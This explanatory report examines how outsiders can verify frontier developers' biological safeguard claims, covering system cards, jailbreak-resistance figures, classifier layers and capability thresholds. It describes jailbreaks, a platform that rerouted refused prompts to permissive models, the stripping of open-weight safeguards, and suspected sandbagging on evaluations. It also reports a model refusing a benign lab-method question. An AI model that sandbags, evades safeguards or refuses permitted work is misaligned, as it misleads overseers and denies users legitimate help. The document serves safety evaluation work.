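# Outside verification of frontier AI developers' biological safeguard claims

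## What developers claim about biological safeguards, and what checking a claim requires

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their models can answer hard questions about virology and laboratory practice, which helps people who make vaccines and might help someone who wants to make a weapon. The companies therefore build biological safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from helping someone cause biological harm, and tell the public that these safeguards are good enough. In outside verification, people who do not work for the company try to find out whether that claim is true.

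Developers make most of these claims in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, accompanies a model's release and describes the model's tests and safeguards.

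### One claim, taken apart

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High for biological and chemical capability, one level below Critical, and reports that the company's leadership found the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November with the same biological level, and the blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's position combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

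Part of a developer's claim concerns what the model can do. OpenAI rates a model High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. The measure is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. Anthropic considers the uplift from its Sonnet 5 model limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop biological weapons, but it is unsure how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

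OpenAI also states that certain safeguards exist. Users cannot easily confirm this, because when they get no answer, they usually cannot tell which mechanism blocked it.

Whether the safeguards work depends on who is using the model. An ordinary user asks once or twice in plain words, and on OpenAI's own prompts in its severe biological category, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses. A determined attacker tries jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Without any filters around it, Astra resisted a fixed set of high-risk biological jailbreaks 97.3% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted them 5.8% of the time, but the prompts were designed to beat earlier models.

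If a model withstands 97.3% of attacks and each attack is independent, at least one attack in a run of fifty would succeed about three times in four. Real attempts are not independent, and filters can also stop attacks that get past the model, so this calculation does not predict actual success rates. It does show why a per-attempt rate cannot establish whether safeguards would stop a persistent attacker. Testers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most or all requests of a forbidden kind. OpenAI accepts that some such jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type and says it aims to make finding them slow and laborious. It promises "meaningful friction" rather than a guarantee.

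Checking a claim also requires knowing which products it covers, because people can use the same model through a chat product, a coding tool or the programming interface (API) on which other companies build. OpenAI says its misuse filters scan all conversations, but also that one newer filter runs only for higher-risk uses and that enforcement practices vary by product. Products with different limits can also share the same weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, which has Astra's weights and is available only to approved organisations. On one test of biological-risk knowledge, it declined 9.4% of the questions and Astra declined 29.2%, so testing Astra in a chat window reveals little about how GPT-Rosalind-6 responds.

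A tester's findings can also go out of date. According to the card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of the GPT-6.2 models after it saw jailbreak resistance decline, so September's evidence about Astra can't be assumed to apply to November's model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

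### The layers of protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes overlapping protections, arranged so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. For biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single bad answer than about a long run of them. Its card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models gives the same reason, that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and there are barriers along the whole chain. An outside tester therefore can't refute the claim with one dangerous answer or establish it with a hundred refusals.

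The layer nearest the user is model-level refusal, in which the model itself is trained to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI trains this behavior on examples from real traffic, invented threat scenarios, and jailbreaks. For users it has flagged as high risk, the company can also switch on a stricter boundary in Astra that covers a wider range of ambiguous requests.

The next safeguard is the system-level classifier, a separate filter that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, regardless of how the model would respond. OpenAI's version has two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower model matches the answer to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some uses, another filter monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity looks suspicious, the system pauses the text on the user's screen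 while a second check decides whether to resume or block it. OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately so that a trick that beats one is less likely to beat the other. Anthropic has added a less selective safeguard. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, its leading model, Fable, hands most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as the safer choice in those fields.

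Monitoring and account bans apply to users rather than single messages. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more deeply with automated tools, and sometimes a human reviews it too. The company can then tighten the account's limits, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Bans don't always keep users out. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* covers five biological cases in which Anthropic banned the accounts involved, and in one of them the operator returned under new identities. That operator had been using an intermediary platform. When Claude, Anthropic's model, rejected a prompt, the platform sent it to other companies' more permissive models, which no single developer's safeguards can prevent.

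Vetted access means giving fuller biological capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. For example, Infobae reports that access to GPT-Rosalind-6 requires a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use, governance, and control over who logs in. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons. Vetted access matters to a verifier because it deliberately loosens other safeguards for approved users, so preventing misuse depends more on how well the developer checks them.

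All of a developer's safeguards depend on keeping the model weights secure. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its classifiers, monitoring or access checks, and could probably train away its refusals too. The evidence that refusals can be trained away comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In an interview published by the US research organisation RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said her team had found that removing the safeguards from such models was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

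### What an outsider may be given

Outside testers include two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026), as well as private organisations. Much of their work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a safeguard fail. What testers can conclude depends on what the developer provides. That may include a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model, or a helpful-only model, which has no learned refusals or filters and is used to measure underlying capability. Some evaluators call helpful-only models "railfree".

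| What the outsider gets | A statement it allows them to test | A statement it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product refuses a given request today | The model would still refuse if the classifier failed |
| A pre-release checkpoint with full safeguards | The launch configuration blocks harmful requests | The version on sale a month later does the same |
| The same checkpoint with classifiers off | The model's own refusals hold | The classifiers catch what the model lets through |
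| A helpful-only model | The model scores above or below a threshold on a given test | Any safeguard works |
| Internal documents | The developer's written reasoning supports its decision | The safeguards run as the documents describe |
| Logs | How detected failures turned out in real use | How much misuse nobody detected |
| Staff | Employees follow the written procedure | The safeguards would survive an attack nobody has tried |

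The evidence for the third row comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, which received several variants of one GPT-6.2 Astra checkpoint before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether the model will help someone evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With full production safeguards, every variant refused every request. With the classifiers off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. Anyone testing only the production version would have missed that the model's own refusals, one of the two main barriers, were almost absent. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio thought this layer mattered because a jailbreak can get past a classifier and a developer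 may turn one off for vetted users.

A low score from a helpful-only model may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not elicit its full ability. OpenAI calls its own capability results a lower bound.

A developer's usage logs contain information that outsiders cannot recover by prompting the model. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* gives an idea of what may be in them, based on Wall Street Journal reporting that made the following events public. OpenAI employees reportedly kept finding problematic answers from GPT-5 after its release in 2025, including step-by-step guides that a high-school biology student could follow. The company suspended the accounts but did not notify any authority, which the law did not require it to do. It also lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

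Outsiders get the deepest access through embedded assessment, in which they work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, but this remains unusual. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they typically do so under custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

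### Verifying, reviewing, recording

People use "independently checked" for three different activities, and much confusion about biological safeguards comes from mixing them up.

Verifying a claim means producing independent evidence that it is true. SecureBio did this for a narrow claim by testing a safeguarded configuration of Astra with its own set of biological requests. The configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The first figure is well below the 0.998 that OpenAI reported from its own severe prompts. The two results are compatible because each organisation chose its own questions and scoring, but anyone relying on OpenAI's figure alone would have overestimated SecureBio's.

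Reviewing a claim means judging the developer's own evidence. OpenAI, for example, built three detailed attack scenarios for testing its safeguards and showed them to selected third parties for feedback. A reviewer in that position can notice a missing pathway or a weak inference, but will probably not find out if the underlying data are wrong.

Recording a claim means noting that somebody made it. News coverage of Anthropic's five cases does this, since the facts come from Anthropic and readers have no second source for them. Recording a claim also repeats any mistakes in it. Anyone who copied one of SecureBio's capability scores from the Astra card in the eight weeks before 30 October copied a wrong figure. OpenAI corrected the score that day from 61.6% to 59.2% because, according to Infobae, the original run had web search switched on and the runs it was compared with did not.

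### Why biology is hard to check

Researchers can settle many arguments about hacking ability by running the attack on an isolated machine. During tests, the model Astra found previously unknown flaws in real software, and OpenAI reported them to the maintainers, who can check the flaws themselves. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told the Financial Times, in an article The Irish Times carried, that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly experiments in a physical laboratory.

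Even those experiments don't directly measure whether AI helps someone build a bioweapon. Guerra pointed out in the same article that nobody can test someone building one, and that a study of whether AI helps people make an influenza virus is often impossible or unwise. She told RAND that information from a model is one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test an agent, weaponise it and release it. Evaluators therefore take what she calls "snapshots" of single steps. Some of OpenAI's snapshots are, for good reason, only distantly related to weapons. In one, the model predicts the evolution of viruses that infect only bacteria. Drawing a conclusion about weapons from such a score takes judgement, and competent people can disagree. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says there is not yet a scientific consensus on how much risk AI poses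 in biology.

Experience also reveals little about whether the safeguards work, because biological attacks are so rare. Several specialists cited Aum Shinrikyo to the Financial Times as the precedent, but the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground used sarin, a chemical weapon. A decade without a biological attack could mean that the safeguards work, or that they don't and hardly anyone attempts one.

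A tester must decide which requests are harmful before reporting that a model refuses them. This is difficult because the same knowledge can be used to make a weapon or a vaccine, and no neutral list of harmful requests exists.

The details that would let outsiders verify a safeguard may also help someone defeat it. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report private for this reason and does not publish its attack scenarios. Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and techniques in its five cases. These decisions are defensible, but they also spare the companies scrutiny, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an omission was necessary or just convenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest a practice from other industries, in which part of an audit team sees the sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement and a redacted report is published. The public would then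 have to trust the auditor, whom the company often pays.

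## What system cards disclose

The system card is a developer's fullest public case for a model's safety, so reading it closely is the easiest check an outsider can make. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 as a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performs. Today's cards are much longer. Turner notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that OpenAI's account of biological capabilities alone fills pages 7 to 22 of that card.

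### Who writes a card and who can change it

The developer writes the system card, chooses its contents and publishes it on its own website. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that many in-house teams and outside evaluators run and review the tests, often under intense time pressure because of the company's commercial schedule. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results in each risk category and its reasoning for releasing a model. Anthropic has promised to publish "key information" without the sensitive details. Under both promises, the company decides how much detail is enough.

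OpenAI published its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the day it released each model, so the public could not examine the case for release beforehand. Outside testers also had little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch. The card gave OpenAI's account of that work at launch, and SecureBio did not publish its own summary until 2 December.

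Only the developer can correct a card, so an outside tester who spots an error must persuade the company to fix it or publish the correction elsewhere. OpenAI does keep a dated change log, which helps readers. In the 26 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI logged six changes, including new scores for a health test that it had run with the wrong settings. It also added a warning to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. thezvi noticed that OpenAI had reworded a passage on AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day.

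Comparing system cards is also an unreliable way to measure improvement. When OpenAI lists an older model's score beside a newer model's, the older score may come from a later version of that model than the one it originally released. OpenAI also changes its policies, graders and test sets between cards, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable.

Developers may publish updates to a system card in separate documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card. OpenAI first described GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to that card, and the page lists two further updates on Luna from October. Anyone who wants OpenAI's current position on Luna has to find the appendix and both updates, then work out which statements still hold.

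Sometimes a model has no card at all. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. In spring 2025 some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

### The STREAM standard

A long system card can still omit a number that readers need. McCaslin and colleagues, who work at organisations including the research institute GovAI, the evaluator METR and SecureBio, wrote STREAM to set out what a card should contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method.

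STREAM has 28 items. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 apply to a single test.

| What the developer should disclose | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | |
| The capability and the threat that the test bears on | Whether a high score has anything to do with weapons |
| Results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out | Whether the developer chose the pass mark after seeing the score |
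| A sample question and answer | How hard the test is, and whether it needs recall or reasoning |
| **Construction and grading** | |
| Number of questions | How far luck could move the score |
| Question format and scoring method | Whether guessing pays, and whether other companies' scores are comparable |
| How the authors wrote and checked the grading criteria | Whether the answer key is right |
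| Human grading: who the graders were | Whether they knew the subject |
| Human grading: the procedure | Whether graders knew which answers came from the model |
| Human grading: how often graders agreed | Whether another panel would have given the same score |
| Automated grading: the model used and any changes to it | Whether the grader is competent to mark the answers |
| Automated grading: the procedure | How strict the marking was |
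| Automated grading: any comparison with people or other graders | Whether the grader marks consistently high or low |
| **Elicitation** | |
| Exact model version | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| Safeguards active in the test, and any adaptation to them | Whether a low score means ignorance or refusal |
| Techniques for drawing out the model's ability | Whether a determined user could get more from it |
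| **Model performance** | |
| Representative figures, such as the mean and maximum | Whether the score is typical or the best of many |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Whether a gap between two models is noise |
| Results under other test conditions | Whether the score depends on one setting, such as web search |
| **Comparison point** | |
| Human baseline: who took part and how the developer recruited them | Whether "expert" means a virologist or a biology graduate |
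| Human baseline: their scores, and how their test differed | Whether people and model faced the same task |
| Human baseline: how the developer got their best work | Whether they had enough time, tools and reason to try |
| No human baseline: the reason | Whether the developer could have had one |
| No human baseline: another comparison, with an explanation | What the bare score means |
| **Interpretation** | |
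| The overall conclusion, tied to the evidence | Which results drove the decision |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered it in advance | Whether any result could have produced a higher risk rating |
| Predictions of near-term performance | How soon the conclusion may go out of date |
| Time allowed for interpretation before release | Whether anyone could have acted on bad news |
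| Notable disagreements | Whether informed people read the results differently |

A developer could report most of these items in a number or a sentence. McCaslin and colleagues cover only how to report a test, not how good it is, so a developer could meet every item with a weak benchmark.

The first version has a larger gap on biological safeguards because it leaves out red-teaming. It covers how a company should report what its model can do, but barely addresses how to report whether refusals and classifiers withstand an attack. The item on active safeguards helps readers interpret capability scores, since a model tested only with its safeguards on may look less dangerous than it would once somebody finds a jailbreak.

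### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the results are weak evidence about the average card. For most tests, two of the three assessors independently marked each applicable item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and recorded their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one assessor made the first assessment of the Gemini card. The companies received the draft judgements and could object before the scores became final.

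The o3 card at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items on its better-reported tests, and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Claude 4 card reached at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini card at most 5 of 19. Combining the best-reported example of each item from the three cards would at least partly satisfy 16 of 23 items, eight of them fully. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already published without evident harm.

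SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, appeared in some form in all three cards. Google gave confidence intervals and OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores, but none gave both. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its harder version, which requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's card would have seen no improvement over o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the card, but it could have explained that its easier format might hide progress.

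Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. Their virology comparison requires caution because the experts took a harder format of the test than Gemini did. Even so, readers learn something very different about a model's knowledge of biology from a comparison with experts than from a comparison with earlier models.

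Seven of the items were not satisfied, even partly, by any of the three cards. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: sample questions, full details of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and the evidence that would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic's card described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating.

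The people who scored the cards had also helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable observers could score some items differently. This matters more for the exact totals than for whether a card contains a sample question. The three cards came out between April and June 2025, so the scores don't cover anything Anthropic or Google has published since. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

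### OpenAI's cards in autumn 2026

OpenAI's more recent cards are better on some of these points. The table of contents of the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests, including "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". That name suggests that OpenAI has moved to the harder question format that showed the difference between o1 and o3.

The GPT-6.2 card gives a sample size for a new test, Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to the passages Turner quotes, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, but 21 is a small sample. If each result gave one right-or-wrong prediction and the model got 70% of them right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 90%, so the test could miss a large difference between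 models. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and disclosing the sample size lets readers see why.

The card also names an outside tester, Sequitur Research. In a simulated laboratory, Sequitur had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and carry out several weeks of work on harmless organisms, including recovering from mistakes, with no human steering once a run had begun. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for worrying uplift on this test, so the card reports how the model performed without stating what result would have led OpenAI to change anything.

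The outside results in the card differ. As thezvi reads them, OpenAI's tests for the High level showed a slight decline from the previous Astra, and its tests for the Critical level showed a small net gain. Sequitur found large improvements, and SecureBio found mixed results. OpenAI deserves credit for printing these results side by side, which is close to what STREAM recommends for disagreements.

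thezvi suspects that the results disagree because the model detected that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI does report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. But the tests also measure different skills, and a model could get better at running a long simulated experiment without getting better at answering questions. The scores alone fit both explanations. If thezvi is right, the scores would understate the model's abilities even if the test method were fully disclosed.

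### Testers in the developer's words

Naming an outside tester tells the reader that somebody looked. It does not show what they concluded, unless the tester can publish as well.

OpenAI also invited two "leading experts in pandemic science" to try to get sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The passage that Turner reproduces does not name the experts. It quotes one conclusion from their internal report, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into novel scenarios. OpenAI withholds the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

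The verdict offers only limited reassurance about new biological threats, the subject of OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI had told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might when first looking for ideas. The threshold also covers help given to an expert, who would ask detailed questions and push back on weak answers. The exercise was not designed to test what such a person could get from the model.

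OpenAI also chose which sentences to quote. The rest of the report might fully support them, or it might contain qualifications that the two experts thought important. There is no sign that OpenAI misrepresented the experts, but readers cannot check because the experts have not published a report of their own. SecureBio, by contrast, published its findings under its own name, so readers can compare them with OpenAI's summary.

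### Trying to check a single figure

OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model, without filters, resisted 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biological jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, attacker models wrote the prompts, including its automated red-teaming system, GPT-Red. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to test whether Astra could resist an unfamiliar attacker. OpenAI also gives 95% confidence intervals.

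A reader can estimate the number of prompts tested from a reported success rate and its interval. For a success rate *p* and an interval that extends a distance *h* on either side, the number of prompts is roughly 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*². At a success rate of 97.3%, an interval of plus or minus one percentage point implies about 1,000 prompts, and plus or minus two points implies about 250. The formula treats the prompts as independent, so if many of them use the same trick, they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent prompts would.

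Astra's failure rate against the unfamiliar attacker was at most 5.4%, double its overall rate. It would be that high only if all the failures came from that attacker's half of the prompts.

To reproduce the result or mount a serious challenge to it, a reader would need:

- the prompts, or a sample with the dangerous parts removed, to see whether the requests would matter to someone making a weapon
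- the actual score for each attacker, since future attackers will resemble the unfamiliar one more than the one Astra trained against
- the grading rule and the grader's error rate, because a few wrong marks matter a great deal when only 2.7% of attacks succeed
- some description of the successful attacks, which may have produced a vague paragraph or a usable procedure
- the exact model version and settings
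- access to that version with the filters switched off

The last of these rules out nearly everyone. Even with every prompt in hand, an outsider could not rerun this test without OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI also runs a harder test in which the attacker reads the model's replies and adapts over several turns. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is closer to the persistent attacker that OpenAI says it worries about, but it makes the grader's reliability more important. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as unsafe, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail about 39% of the time over 50 attempts. A grader that missed unsafe answers would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that both model and grader must be reliable at high budgets and treats the results as "directional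 rather than definitive".

That card's summary also reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, spent searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures effort, so to judge the safeguards a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found, how serious they were, whether the fixes worked and whether the rate of discovery was falling when the search stopped. It would be encouraging if such a long search found nothing, but if it was still finding jailbreaks at the end, that would suggest more remain.

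### Do the reasons for secrecy cover what is missing?

The most serious reason for withholding detail is that it could help an attacker. This justifies keeping back successful jailbreaks, dangerous answers and whatever the two pandemic experts extracted. It may also justify some vagueness about failure rates, since a breakdown by topic would show an attacker where the safeguards are weakest. It can't explain why a company would leave out the sample size, the human baseline, a measure of agreement between graders or the number of days it allowed for interpreting the results.

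Developers may also worry that published questions will end up in training data, letting models score well from memory. This is a good reason not to publish a whole benchmark, but Reed and colleagues point out that a single example carries much less risk, and that OpenAI published redacted examples in 2024.

Another likely motive for withholding details is their commercial value, particularly for elicitation methods, which get the best performance out of a model. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies might keep details of these methods private for this reason or because they could aid attackers. Both concerns are plausible, and an outsider can't tell from the omission alone which one was decisive.

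Specifying what evidence would have changed a conclusion is difficult partly for scientific reasons. Companies may prefer to weigh many results together, and the right weights are uncertain. A developer could still publish a provisional list of warning signs before testing and explain any departures from it later. Reed and colleagues propose this and note that OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally.

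When a developer is justified in withholding details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the card. Reed and colleagues counted an item as satisfied when a developer did this. This approach would suit the pandemic experts' exercise. Someone outside OpenAI could read the full internal report, confirm that the quoted verdict is a fair summary and state how many hours and prompts it was based on, without revealing the findings. The experts' own verdict isn't an independent check, because they ran the exercise and OpenAI selected the words.

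## Checking the capability judgement that decides which safeguards apply

Before choosing safeguards for a model, a developer judges for itself how dangerous the model is, based on whether it has crossed a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework. If the developer underestimates the danger, the safeguards may work as designed and still be too weak.

### The thresholds and the latest decisions

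OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold, which concerns people with little training, and a higher one, which mainly concerns new weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Novices | Creating a known severe threat | GPT-6.2, November 2026: reached |
| OpenAI: Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without a person | GPT-6.2: not reached |
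| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026: reached |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Teams without world-leading specialists | Developing a novel weapon from start to finish, with the model in the specialists' place | Claude Opus 5.5: not reached |

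The CB-1 wording follows *CB Threat Models*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's policy. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets its threshold at a model that helps actors with low to moderate resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

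Anthropic has reworded its CB-2 threshold, a change it calls a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the older text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer text requires that the model could functionally replace world-leading specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That judgement is easier to understand under the newer wording than under the older one.

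No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed the finding on Opus 5.5. The closest thing is MCNAIR's review, posted on the forum LessWrong, of Anthropic's similar finding for Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR worked from public evidence and pointed out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work, which outsiders can't simply rerun. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of was from May 2026.

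Anthropic also judges the capability of some models by comparing them with stronger ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and Anthropic later described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. This approach saves work and is reasonable if the comparison is sound, but a mistake about the strongest model could carry over to the weaker ones.

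### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A test can rule a danger out if any dangerous model would almost certainly pass it. A model that can't answer troubleshooting questions about viruses probably can't guide a beginner through making one, so a low score is reassuring, provided the testers got the model to perform at its best. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because answering questions is only part of what a dangerous model would have to do. Proving that requires showing that people get further with the model than without it on a task close to the dangerous one.

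A test provides almost no information once harmless models pass it nearly as often as dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 in 100 dangerous models would pass a test, but only 10 in 100 harmless ones. A fail then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 90. If harmless models improve until 95 in 100 of them pass, hardly any model fails, and a pass multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.04.

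Developers first applied their stronger safeguards without having confirmed that their models posed the danger. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company applied its stricter protections because it could not rule out the uplift they were meant to guard against. This is a sensible way to treat the lower threshold, since a mistake there means too much protection rather than too little.

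Safeguards can also be too strict. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models how to prepare clinical samples using a particular method. Opus 5 answered, but Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A notice in the product said that Opus 5.5 "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result". Anthropic had placed both models at CB-1, so its safeguards can evidently change without a model crossing a published threshold, and anyone who checked only the threshold would miss the change.

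Finding that a model has not reached the higher threshold is riskier than finding that it has. If the developer is wrong, it may release the model with too little protection, and it also has a commercial interest in reaching this finding. Outside confirmation would be most useful here. But according to *Section 2*, from the same third-party notes as the CB-1 wording, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The first model assessed under that policy, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated many of the concrete tests, which left more to judgement. An overall assessment may well be more honest when the tests have stopped working, but it will be harder for an outsider to show that it is wrong.

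### What benchmarks can still show

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions, shows why the tests stopped working. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. Models are now far above the human reference point, though they could still gain about forty points. Nobody can tell from the scores whether the six points between a model at 55% and one at 61% would matter to someone trying to make a virus.

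The problem affects more than one test. SecureBio put more than three years of its results on a public dashboard, partly to detect when tests saturate, and found that frontier models scored above expert baselines. METR (2026), one of the organisers of a laboratory trial, writes that companies used to rely on models scoring below experts to help rule out risk, but that the benchmarks alone are no longer enough because models now beat experts on most of them.

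Harder tests exist. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each agent to choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%). This low score may be some evidence against CB-2, since a model that picks the wrong experiment is a poor substitute for a leading specialist. But it could understate what an expert could do with the model. The agents did better when they got a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had knowledge they failed to apply, and an expert could supply such hints.

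Newer benchmarks also test tasks closer to laboratory work, but they do not measure what happens in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan the assembly and copying of DNA. It does not directly measure whether a model improves results at the bench, a limitation stated in the paper.

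Safeguards also make it hard for outsiders to measure capability using the public versions of models. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on choosing and operating specialised biology software. Many scored near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. Part of the drop came from refusals and filters, which often stopped the leading closed models from answering. Models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the realistic questions, so some of the drop reflected limited capability. To measure how much of it did for a model that keeps refusing, testers would need a helpful-only version, and the developer decides who gets one.

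### A trial with 153 novices

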